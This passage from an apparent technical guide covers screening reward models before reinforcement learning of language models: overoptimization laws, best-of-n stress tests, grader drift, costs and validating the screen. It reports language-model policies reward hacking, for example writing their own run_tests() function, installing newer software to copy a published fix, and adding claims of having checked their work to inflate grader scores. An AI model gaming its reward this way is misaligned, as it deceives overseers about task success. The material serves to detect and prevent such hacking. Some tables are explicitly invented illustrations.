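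An exact verifier would instead make the sentence rarer. For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance with the exact advantage is the feature's frequency multiplied by the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues defined, which is negative for this sentence.

The team can say that answers should grow longer with A than with B or C, but not how many tokens A would add, because it has no earlier run from which to fit a coefficient. It also can't forecast habits that are absent from the stored rollouts, because the covariance is zero for any feature that no answer contains, however much a candidate would reward it. Rare features are hard to forecast too. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, only 3% of the answers contained a list of external resources, and the fitted coefficient for that feature was 3.9, about a tenth of the others. The team would therefore need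 a separate coefficient for any rare feature, even if it had one for length.

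## How long the result holds once the policy starts to change

Every test so far uses answers from the starting policy, but training changes the policy. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score high only because the reward model overrates them. The reward model's error rate can therefore rise during a run even though the reward model itself stays the same.

C's errors are easy to find because 15% of the stored rollouts contain a claim that the answer has been checked. Suppose a reward model also overrates some trick that appears in one answer in 10,000. If the rollouts were independent, a set of 3,200 would have a 73% chance of containing no example of the trick. A training run with 512 rollouts per step would produce an example about every 20 steps. If that answer scored high and the other seven in its group got the same low score, GRPO would give it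 an advantage of 2.6.

### The first measurements of overoptimization

Researchers had often seen quality fall while the reward rose, but measuring the effect takes very many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the gold reward. They also used this model to label pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those pairs. They then optimized a policy against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and later fell.

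If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimization reduces it, with separate values for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the peak's $d$, or four times its KL divergence. The researchers chose this curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

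Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

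Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward would bring on average

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of gold reward. Quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. Since it did fall, the proxies' errors probably included systematic ones, which the policy could seek out.

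The amount of preference data also limits how far optimization can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain in gold reward:

$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of labelled comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend letting the policy move about $\log(pM)$ nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) Even with $p = 1$, this is only 8.0 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. A hundred times as much data extends the useful range by just 4.6 nats.

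In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the predicted square-root relationship accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues optimized by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting answers according to their scores, not by reinforcement learning. Their theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all others.

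### Why a low error rate does not protect the policy

Suppose that a reward model gives its highest scores to a set of bad answers and scores everything else correctly. The bad answers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the starting policy's answers to each prompt. A policy that writes only these bad answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the starting policy of exactly

$$\text{KL} = \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

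That is 4.6 nats if $\varepsilon$ is 1%, 6.9 nats if it is one in 1,000 and 13.8 nats if it is one in a million. Making the errors ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats. So even if the error rate on the starting policy's answers is low, the trained policy can end up writing only bad answers if it can move far enough.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point helps. If training makes no answer more than $c$ times as likely as it was, the bad answers can make up at most $c\varepsilon$ of the total, which is 5% when $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $c$ is 5. A KL penalty does not enforce such a limit, because it acts on the average change and a rare answer contributes little to the average. Raising a trick from one answer in 10,000 to one in ten increases the KL divergence by only about 0.6 nats.

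The penalty may also be too weak to matter. Suppose a trick initially appears in one answer in 10,000 and earns 0.05 extra points. With the KL penalty of 0.005 that Wang and colleagues used, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty would use the trick in 69% of its answers. Real runs usually stop well before reaching this policy, but their updates move towards it.

Aouad and colleagues cite a related earlier proof for reward models that are linear functions of an answer's features. With enough comparisons, the fitted reward model converges on the true one, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A policy trained on deliberately pessimistic scores succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers.

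### Stored rollouts as a stress test

Best-of-n sampling gives a preview of this pressure without training, because it selects the answers that the reward model scores highest. For each prompt, the team sorts its $N = 16$ stored rollouts from the lowest score to the highest. The expected gold reward of the top-scored answer among $n$ of them is

$$Q_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_{(i)},$$

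where $g_{(i)}$ is the gold reward of the rollout in position $i$. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $n$ rollouts in which that rollout has the top score. For $n = 8$, the highest-scoring rollout gets a weight of 50%, the next one 27% and the one after that 13%. Gao and colleagues used an unbiased estimator of this kind because it is less noisy than drawing sets at random. The last point, $n = 16$, is still the noisiest, since it depends on a single rollout per prompt.

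The team averages $Q_n$ over prompts and plots it against $n$, next to the same calculation for the proxy reward. The proxy curve never falls, because adding answers to a set cannot lower the top score. The gold curve should rise with it. If the gold curve flattens or turns down, the answers the reward model scores highest are worse than those it scores moderately well. Within-prompt accuracy can miss this fault because it weights mistakes near the bottom of the ranking as heavily as mistakes at the top.

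In the invented example, the exact verifier supplies the gold reward for the 120 mathematics and code prompts that have both correct and wrong answers. The figures for $n = 16$ are those the team already has for the top-scored answer.

| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: selected answer is correct | 50% | 57% | 63% | 67% | 70% |
| B: selected answer is correct | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |
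| C: selected answer is correct | 50% | 60% | 66% | 68% | 66% |
| C: selected answer claims to have been checked | 15% | 20% | 25% | 31% | 38% |

B and C are level at $n = 2$, as their similar within-prompt accuracy would suggest, but 18 points apart at $n = 16$. C's drop from 68% to 66% could be chance. The steady increase in the last row is less likely to be, and it shows what the policy would probably learn from C.

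### How far the stress test reaches

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on how far best-of-n sampling moves from the starting policy:

$$\text{KL} \leq \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Answers per prompt | Largest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats |
| 16 | 1.8 nats |
| 64 | 3.2 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats |

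The true distance can be much smaller than the formula gives. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the two and includes examples in which the exact divergence levels off as $n$ grows. A policy that has only two equally likely answers to a prompt can't move more than $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats, however many times the team samples it.

Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than best-of-n sampling does. Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL divergence, and that without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Storing more rollouts can't make up the difference, because best-of-n sampling needs about $e^{K+1}$ answers per prompt to reach a distance of $K$ nats, which is about 400 answers for 5 nats and 60,000 for 10. A team that looks up the KL divergence of an earlier run should check whether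 it was logged per token or per answer, since 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over an answer of 500 tokens.

The stress test may still be informative after the run passes 1.8 nats, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy reward, which suggests a more practical limit based on reward. If the starting policy's average score is 0.50 and its best of 16 averages 0.80, the test is informative until the average reward in training reaches about 0.80. The match is only approximate, because reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n did, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak.

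Neither limit applies to rare tricks. If a trick occurs once in 10,000 answers, best-of-16 sampling would select it for at most 0.16% of prompts, but a training run can make it common while moving the policy less than one nat of KL divergence from where it started.

### Proof checkers that lost accuracy during training

Formal mathematics is a good place to measure how quickly an evaluation of a reward model stops holding as the policy changes, because a program called Lean can check whether any proof is valid. Lean is slow, so in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), Milikic, Bamas and colleagues trained language models to predict its results. They used these evaluators in GRPO runs with an 8-billion-parameter policy. Lean supplied the reward for the 29% to 44% of proofs that it finished checking in time, and the evaluator scored most of the rest.

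The researchers compared three evaluators. The smallest was a classifier built on ModernBERT, which has 395 million parameters. Another was built on Qwen3-8B and answered with a single word. The third added a second stage, which predicted Lean's error messages, and accepted a proof only if both stages did. The researchers later measured each evaluator's accuracy in its own run by running Lean on all the rollouts from steps 25, 125 and 250. The last column gives the share of 488 test problems that the policy solved at the first attempt after about 170 steps.

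| Evaluator | Accuracy on a fixed benchmark | Accuracy at steps 25, 125, 250 | Invalid proofs accepted at steps 25, 125, 250 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 87.8% | 87.9%, 81.9%, 81.7% | 17.8%, 25.7%, 28.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-8B classifier | 83.1% | 81.1%, 68.0%, 59.6% | 37.0%, 56.9%, 74.1% | 57.6% |
| ModernBERT classifier | 58.6% | 58.2%, 29.0%, 33.7% | 87.6%, 99.3%, 99.6% | 48.4% |

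The policy solved 53.8% of the problems before training and 62.4% after training with Lean alone. The two-stage evaluator worked almost as well as Lean alone, while the ModernBERT classifier left the policy worse than before training.

At step 25, all three evaluators were within two points of their benchmark accuracy. The better two were 7 points apart then and 22 points apart at step 250. An early test would have ranked the three correctly and ruled out the ModernBERT classifier, which already accepted seven out of eight invalid proofs. It would not have shown that the Qwen3-8B classifier was about to lose another 21 points of accuracy.

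The table also shows why a team should track false positives separately from accuracy. The ModernBERT classifier's accuracy rose slightly between steps 125 and 250, although it accepted even more of the invalid proofs. A checker that accepts nearly everything has an accuracy close to the share of proofs that are valid, so its accuracy can rise when the policy writes more valid proofs.

Checking some of the rollouts exactly with Lean seems to have protected the policy, which solved 62.2% of the problems with those checks but 59.0% when the two-stage evaluator supplied every reward. Most of these results come from a single run, although a second run with the two-stage evaluator and Lean scored a similar 62.7%. The accuracy figures cover all rollouts, including those that got their reward from Lean, so they do not show how many rewards were wrong.

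### Graders chosen on the starting policy's answers

Mahmoud and colleagues did something close to screening before they trained. The starting policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts from the training set. Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidate graders check the answers against lists of criteria, and measured how often each grader agreed with the majority of three stronger judges. They picked a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the judges on 82.9% of medical and 75.8% of science criteria, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92.1% of both.

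They then trained a copy of the policy with each grader in each subject and tested it every 25 steps. At each test, they calculated the share of criteria the grader counted as newly met since the previous test that all three judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader in medicine to a similar extent.

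The difference also appeared on HealthBench, which the researchers used as an outside test of the medical policies. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. This result is compatible with Plesner and colleagues' finding that cheap verifiers often train good policies, because their HealthBench comparison ended after about 100 steps, and the weak grader's policy was still improving at that point.

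Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause and found that the mix of causes hardly changed during training. In 36% of cases the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the required claim. The proportions were also similar for both graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. For graders of this kind, a team can use the stored rollouts to learn which kinds of mistake to expect, even if it can't tell how often they will happen later.

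### Predicting reward hacking before a run

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict when it would become common during a training run. They trained policies on programming problems whose grading had a deliberate flaw. In one version, they told the policy in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, and the policy could get full reward by writing that function itself. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts contained a hack.

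The researchers argue that tests on the starting policy alone cannot predict the onset of hacking. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the onset than policies that hacked less. For the same policy, the timing also varied widely when the researchers changed the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per prompt, and it differed even between exact repeats of a run. More rollouts could bring the onset forward, probably because they make the policy more likely to find a rare hack.

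The SimHack simulator is therefore fitted to earlier runs. For every prompt, it tracks the probabilities that the policy will solve the problem, hack it or do neither. It samples rollouts from these probabilities and updates them with the fitted rules, which include the effect that a hack on one prompt has on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in eight unseen training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each set-up to predict further runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

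The simulator replaces many large training runs, but it still needs reference runs in the same environment, prompts from the same pool and a detector for the hacks. The experiments varied the training set-up but kept the reward fixed within each environment, so a team comparing three reward models would probably need reference runs with each.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, had more success with a quantity measured at the starting state. They also trained policies on tasks with a loophole, where a cheap check accepted hacks and a stronger check could catch them. Because strong checks are usually expensive, each run applied them to only some of the accepted answers and reduced the reward of any hack they caught. The runs differed in which answers they checked and how large the reduction was. For each design, the researchers calculated

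$$J = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in H} A_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of rollouts in a group, $H$ the set of hacks among them and $A_i$ the advantage of rollout $i$ after any correction. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so each group's term equals the covariance between hacking and advantage. $J$ is therefore the covariance forecast with hacking as the feature.

A negative $J$ predicts that training will suppress hacking to below 2% of rollouts, and a positive $J$ predicts that at least 10% will still be hacks at the end. These predictions were correct for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions the researchers recorded beforehand. In the other three, the final rate fell between the two thresholds. In one of those three, $J$ predicted that hacking would persist, but it almost disappeared for about 15 steps before it came back. The rate was 7.9% at the end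 of the run and rose above 40% when the researchers continued it, so stopping a test early can be misleading.

The sign of $J$ was more useful than its size. One design had a more negative $J$ than another throughout training but left more hacking (47.8% of rollouts compared with 31.3%). The evidence comes from two environments, and Li and colleagues did not compare $J$ with a simpler predictor. Their runs lasted 40 steps and started from policies that already hacked in about a quarter of rollouts, so the stored answers contained plenty of examples of hacking. The results do not show that the method works for a hack the policy has not yet discovered. They also do not establish the timing, which SimHack tries to predict.

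### Looking for exploits before training

If random rollouts are unlikely to contain a rare exploit, the team has to search for it. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of large language models, describes such a search for coding tasks. In one common exploit, the policy installed a newer release of the software it was supposed to repair and copied the published fix. Xiaomi's developers removed leaked solutions and restricted network access, then had a separate agent look for remaining loopholes. The agent found many that had not appeared in earlier training. The developers kept closing the loopholes and rerunning the agent until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

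They tested the graders as well. In their coding tasks, an agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent independently judged the solutions and flagged disagreements with the reward. For other professional tasks, they collected rollouts from models of different ability and wrote adversarial solutions that looked correct but didn't do the work. They used both to revise criteria that were too strict or too lenient.

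A team can test its candidate reward models in the same way. The team tells the starting policy, or a stronger model, what each reward model is known to reward, and asks it to write answers that will score highly without solving the task. It then compares their scores with those of honest answers to the same prompts. If an adversarial answer outscores most of the correct ones, the reward model needs repair. The team must keep these results separate from those of the random sample, because obviously bad answers inflate accuracy. Failing to find a high-scoring adversarial answer is weak evidence that the reward model is robust, since the result depends on the searcher's skill.

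Rollouts from the later steps of an earlier run are another source of difficult answers. By then the policy has learned to score well with a reward model, and its mistakes are ones that training actually produced. These rollouts are biased against the reward model used in that run, because they include the answers that exploited it. If the run used candidate A, for example, B and C would look better than A even if all three had equally many weaknesses, because no policy has yet learned to exploit those of B and C. The team should therefore use late rollouts to find faults in a candidate, and to rank candidates only if none of them supplied the reward for the run.

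### Rechecking during the run

The team should repeat the main measurements (within-prompt accuracy, both error rates, reward spread and average gold reward) on fresh rollouts at regular checkpoints, using the same reference labels as before. It should continue until the end of the run, because some changes appear late. The two-stage proof evaluator lost six points of accuracy between steps 25 and 125 and then held steady, but the weak medical grader's policy did not start to get worse until after step 200. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the order of the reward edits had reversed by the final steps of a 200-step run.

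Using the same prompts at every checkpoint lets the team detect smaller changes, just as it does when comparing two candidates. With 120 usable prompts and the same planning values as before, reusing the prompts narrows the 95% interval for a change in accuracy from ±6.3 to ±2.7 points. At a later checkpoint, the policy may solve some prompts every time, which leaves no pairs to compare for those prompts. The team can replace them, but should then compare checkpoints only on the prompts they share.

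The training reward can't replace these checks, because in all four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues it reached its maximum at or near the last checkpoint, whether or not the policy was still improving. For rewards based on written criteria, they propose a warning sign that needs no judge. The policy first writes answers with the criteria in view, and the researchers then measure how much less probable the same answers are when the policy sees only the prompt. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. It followed the judges' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in those scores. A team can calculate the gap often and wait to collect the full set of labels until the gap stops shrinking.

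Some checks should use a different standard from the reward. Even with the strong grader, judges who saw the criteria preferred the trained policy, while judges who did not see them preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. More careful grading against the same criteria would not have revealed this.

Xiaomi also audited rollouts throughout training and set the reward to zero for any hack its grader confirmed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts for both models. The true rate may be higher, because this figure excludes hacks the grader missed.

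If accuracy falls or gold reward stalls while the proxy reward keeps rising, the team can stop training and keep the best earlier checkpoint, or update the reward model with the new labels before continuing. Milikic and colleagues suggest updating their evaluators between training cycles with the Lean verdicts from earlier cycles, but they have not tested this. An updated reward model is a new candidate, so the team has to screen it again on rollouts from the checkpoint where training will resume.

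## Costs, decision rules and testing the screen itself

Screening saves money only if the training runs it avoids would have cost more than the screen. The comparison also has to include the less visible risk of rejecting a reward model that would have trained a better policy.

### What the tests cost

Wang and colleagues report the compute for their training runs separately from everything else. Their 54 main runs, of 200 steps each, took 770 GPU-hours, or about 14 per run. All the runs in the paper took about 2,950. Sampling, scoring and training reward models took less than 100 GPU-hours for the whole paper, about as much as seven main runs. Preliminary, failed and discarded work took at least 400 more, so a team should budget about 15% more GPU-hours than its planned runs require.

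Many teams will see a less favourable ratio. Wang and colleagues did not have to pay for human labels and did not count staff time. Each of their main runs also sampled 102,400 short answers, 32 times as many as a screening set of 3,200 rollouts. The ratio is very different for agents that work through long tasks. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. One of their runs has only 75 steps of 64 rollouts but takes roughly a day on eight GPUs, or about 190 GPU-hours.

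| Training run | Rollouts in one run | 3,200 rollouts as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, chat answers | 102,400 | 3% |
| Xie and colleagues, science answers | 25,600 | 13% |
| Wan and colleagues, computer tasks | 4,800 | 67% |

A rollout takes about 144 GPU-seconds in the computer tasks and 0.5 in the chat experiment, including training. A team that trains agents on computer tasks should store fewer rollouts or reuse the first steps of an earlier run.

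Large judges take longer to score answers. In the runs of Xie and colleagues, the 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts needed about 3.3 seconds of judge time per answer, while the 1.7B probe needed 0.3. Scoring 3,200 rollouts would take almost nine hours of judge time with three candidates of the first kind and less than one hour with three of the second. At the price that Plesner and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.6, 3,200 reference labels would add about 430 dollars. Human labels would take 160 hours of work, which can easily cost more than several training runs.

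However, the team pays for rollouts and labels only once. Adding a fourth candidate a month later costs only the scoring and analysis, if the starting policy and the prompts have not changed.

### When screening pays

Suppose the team would otherwise train a policy with every candidate and keep the best one. A screen that removes $k$ candidates pays if

$$kR > S + qL,$$

where $R$ is the cost of one training run, including the evaluation of its policy, and $S$ is the cost of the screen. The last term is the expected loss from a wrong rejection: $q$ is the probability that the screen removes the best candidate, and $L$ is the value of the difference between the best policy and the one the team gets instead.

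The figures below continue the invented example, at $2 per GPU-hour and $80 per staff hour. Only the judge's price is real. People check labels only for the writing prompts, because an exact verifier covers mathematics and code.

| Item | Amount | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling 3,200 rollouts | 5 GPU-hours | 10 |
| Scoring them with A, B and C | 10 GPU-hours | 20 |
| Judge labels for 640 writing rollouts | About 13 cents each | 85 |
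| Hand labels for 40 pairs of writing rollouts | 8 hours for two people together | 640 |
| Reading the wrong answers that got top scores | 96 answers, 5 hours | 400 |
| Setting up the tests and analysing the results | 16 hours | 1,280 |
| Total | | 2,435 |

Staff time makes up 95% of the total. If a full run takes 1,500 GPU-hours, it costs 3,000 dollars, and training with all three candidates costs 9,000. Screening followed by a single run costs 5,435 dollars, which is 3,565 less. If a wrong choice would cost 10,000 dollars, the screen saves money as long as $q$ is below 36%. Picking one of the three at random would give a $q$ of 67%. If a wrong choice would cost 50,000 dollars, $q$ has to be below 7%, which is hard to achieve with tests that could not separate B from C on accuracy.

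The team can reduce the risk by keeping two candidates and giving each a short pilot run. If each pilot is the first fifth of a full run, the winner's pilot costs nothing extra, because training continues from it, and the loser's pilot adds 600 dollars. The highest acceptable $q$ falls from 36% to 30%, but the actual $q$ should also fall if the pilots are a good guide to which candidate is better.

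If a team can afford only one run, screening cannot save any runs, so its only benefit is a better choice of candidate. It is worth the cost if it raises the chance of picking the best candidate by more than $S/L$, which is 24 percentage points for a loss of 10,000 dollars and 5 points for a loss of 50,000. High stakes therefore favour training with more candidates if the team can afford it, and screening otherwise.

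For a small policy, the screen can cost more than the training. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, a run of the size in the ledger costs about 29 dollars, which is less than the cost of half an hour of staff time. A team with runs that cheap should train several times with each of the three candidate reward models and spend its staff time evaluating the resulting policies.

The main weakness of the calculation is that the team does not know $q$. If the chosen reward model ruins the policy, the team notices the mistake, loses one run and some time, and tries the next candidate. But if the policy turns out decent, nothing alerts the team when a rejected candidate would have produced a better one.

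### From rejection to ranking

Because wrong rejections are hard to notice, the team should reject outright only on gross failures, where the evidence is strongest. These include within-prompt accuracy no better than chance, frequent missing verdicts, tied scores for most pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and a false-positive rate so high that most wrong answers pass. The team sets the thresholds before looking at any scores, and rejects a candidate only if the whole 95% interval lies on the wrong side of a threshold. None of the three candidates fails this test. Even A, the least accurate, orders 66% of pairs correctly.

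If a candidate's fault has a known cause, the team should repair it before ranking the candidates. C gives extra points to answers that claim to have been checked, so the team deletes that claim from every answer before C scores it. On 120 fresh prompts, again with invented results, C's top-scored answer is now correct 79% of the time instead of 66%. B reaches 83% on the same prompts. A's near-ties are harder to repair. A larger constant in GRPO's denominator would reduce their influence but would not improve A's ranking of answers.

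The team then ranks the remaining candidates by one measure chosen in advance, here how often the top-scored answer is correct. Differences within the margin of error count as ties. The team moves B and the repaired C on to the pilot and drops A, which scored 70%.

### A repair with the policy's own rollouts

Wan and colleagues used stored rollouts to adjust a reward model instead of choosing between several. Their judge, a 9-billion-parameter model, uses an agent's screenshots to score the attempt from 0 to 100 on seven measures, such as how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of failure is. A regression model made of 200 shallow decision trees then combines these scores into one number.

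For training, they refitted the regression to about 1,000 rollouts from the untrained policy, labelled as successes or failures using the benchmark's own rules. They dropped two of the seven scores because those two describe the task and should therefore be equal for every rollout in a group. They also constrained the regression so that its output could not fall when one of the other five scores improved. They did not change the judge.

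They tested the refit on tasks in Impress, a presentation program, with UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the policy. A third run used the benchmark's rules as the reward.

| Reward | Success on training tasks | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's rules | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| Judge, regression fitted to public benchmarks only | 30.2% | 36.5% |
| Judge, regression fitted to the policy's rollouts | 30.1% | 38.8% |

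Including the policy's own rollouts in the fit added 2.3 points on the test tasks. Repeated runs in this project had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The gain could easily be chance. The judge's lead over the rules is clearer, at 6.1 points even for the fit that used none of the policy's rollouts, but it comes from only 23 test tasks.

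The comparison also favours the refit, because the same rules that labelled the 1,000 rollouts also decide which test attempts count as successes. A regression that copied the rules' mistakes would get credit for them. Such rules do make mistakes. On another benchmark, a strong judge disagreed with the rules on 71 of about 1,000 attempts, and a person who did not know which verdict was which sided with the judge 48 times.

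Wan and colleagues also tried three ways of turning the judge's output into a reward. Test success was 35.9% with a pass-or-fail reward, 33.6% with a continuous one, and 38.8% when the continuous reward included scores for individual steps, as in the table. Either these choices matter about as much as the refit, or all the differences are noise. In both cases, a team should screen the exact reward value that training will use, after every conversion and correction.

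A repair needs to be tested on data that was not used to fit it. If labels are scarce, the team can divide the prompts into five parts, fit the repair on four, test it on the fifth, and rotate until every part has been the test set. Wan and colleagues checked the regression for public benchmarks this way, although they split the data by attempt rather than by prompt. Its scores on three benchmarks changed by −0.7, +1.6 and −0.5 points, so it had memorized little.

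### What a pilot run can get wrong

A pilot run is the first part of a full run and uses the same policy, prompts, learning rate and KL penalty. The team compares the policies at the end of the pilot using reference labels, because the proxy reward rises in both good and bad runs.

It also helps to compare the rise in success rate under the reward model with the rise under the benchmark's rules. Wan and colleagues scored every training rollout both ways. When the reward model was CUAJudge, a competing judge, the success rate rose by 30.1 points under the judge but only 5.1 under the rules. With their own judge, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points. A large rise in a pilot that the rules don't confirm is a good reason to stop.

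The most serious risk with a pilot is stopping too soon. In the main experiment of Wang and colleagues, a 30-step pilot would have ranked the reward edits in nearly the opposite order to their ranking at step 200. Even a 100-step pilot would have ended before the collapse in a later batch, where they trained three policies with a very weak KL penalty of 0.00125 and a reward model that gave lower scores for formatting. The policies added a little formatting for about 150 steps, then quickly removed it while their answers grew, until every answer reached the length limit. By the end, their gold reward was 0.48 standard deviations lower than in the comparison runs.

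Under RLOO, a policy may be ahead in a short pilot because its reward model has a wider spread of scores, which makes the policy train faster, and not because the reward model is better. The edited reward models of Wang and colleagues had up to 1.56 times the spread of the placebo. When the researchers gave all the reward models the same spread, the average growth in answer length under the three with the widest original spreads fell from 134 to 68 tokens, although a longer baseline explains part of that drop. The team should equalize the spreads before a pilot with RLOO, or compare the policies at the same KL divergence.

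Chance differences between runs also limit what a comparison can detect. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a true gap of 3 points takes about seven runs per candidate, by the same power calculation as for prompts. Using the same random seed and prompt order for both candidates may reduce that number. A pilot with a smaller policy takes less compute, but its results may lead to rejecting a reward model that would suit the larger one. Plesner and colleagues found that verifier errors did more harm to small policies.

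The results of a pilot on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Wan and colleagues tried a version of their reward that also gave each step of an attempt its own advantage. Across two policies and three kinds of task, the change in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points and averaged −1.6. A team that piloted only one combination of policy and task could have concluded either that this version helped or that it hurt.

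A single pilot can therefore catch a candidate that fails early, but it can't show which of two close candidates is better. In the invented example, the pilots raise the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points with B and 5 with C, a difference too small to separate them. But with C, the share of answers containing a phrase such as "I have gone over each step again" rises from 2% to 17%. The policy now produces these phrases in place of the deleted sentence, so the team stops C's run and continues B's.

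### Testing the screen

The team can learn whether the screen works only by comparing its forecasts with results over many reward models. Choosing B and getting a good policy is not enough, because A might have done equally well.

Anyone testing the screen has to write down its forecasts before the runs start, along with the result that would count as a failure. Wang and colleagues did this for their follow-up experiments, setting numerical criteria for 19 hypotheses. Nine held, four held in part or only in some conditions, and six failed. Without the list, they could easily have reported only the nine that held. They also kept a dated log of changes to the plan. In one case they noticed that two reward models had different spreads, cancelled the runs before looking at any results, and started again.

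The team also has to train with some of the candidates it rejected. Otherwise it only ever sees results for candidates that passed, and can't estimate how often the screen is wrong about the others. It can pick one rejected candidate in four at random, for example, and count each result four times to represent the ones it did not train. Even then, the estimate improves slowly. If the team trains with $n$ rejected candidates and all of them produce poor policies, the share of good candidates among the rejected could still be as high as

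$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

with 95% confidence. That is 45% for five candidates and 26% for ten. Running these tests with a small policy makes them affordable, at the price of some doubt about larger ones.

Each reward model needs training runs with several seeds because noise in the policies' results makes a good screen look less accurate than it is. If the standard deviation is 2 points both for true differences between policies and for repeated runs with the same reward model, even a perfect forecast would have an expected correlation of only about 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging four runs per reward model raises that correlation to 0.89.

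Policy quality should be measured in a way that the screen did not use. Otherwise, a reward model that matches a judge's preferences gets credit for the match twice, once in the screen and again in the final evaluation. Xie and colleagues, who used GPT-4o for both the labels and the final grades, checked the policy trained with their 1.7B probe in two independent ways. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, members of the research team preferred the trained policy 72 times and the starting policy 6 times, with the rest tied or unsure. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no judge, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

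Both checks support the claim that training improved the policy. They do not test the ranking of the five judges, because the researchers did not repeat the checks for the policies trained with the other four. To validate a screen, a team needs the independent measure for every policy in the comparison.

### How little nine reward models can settle

Studies of this kind usually report a correlation between a measure of the reward models and the quality of their policies. The interval around it depends mostly on the number of reward models. Fisher's method first transforms the correlation,

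$$z = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

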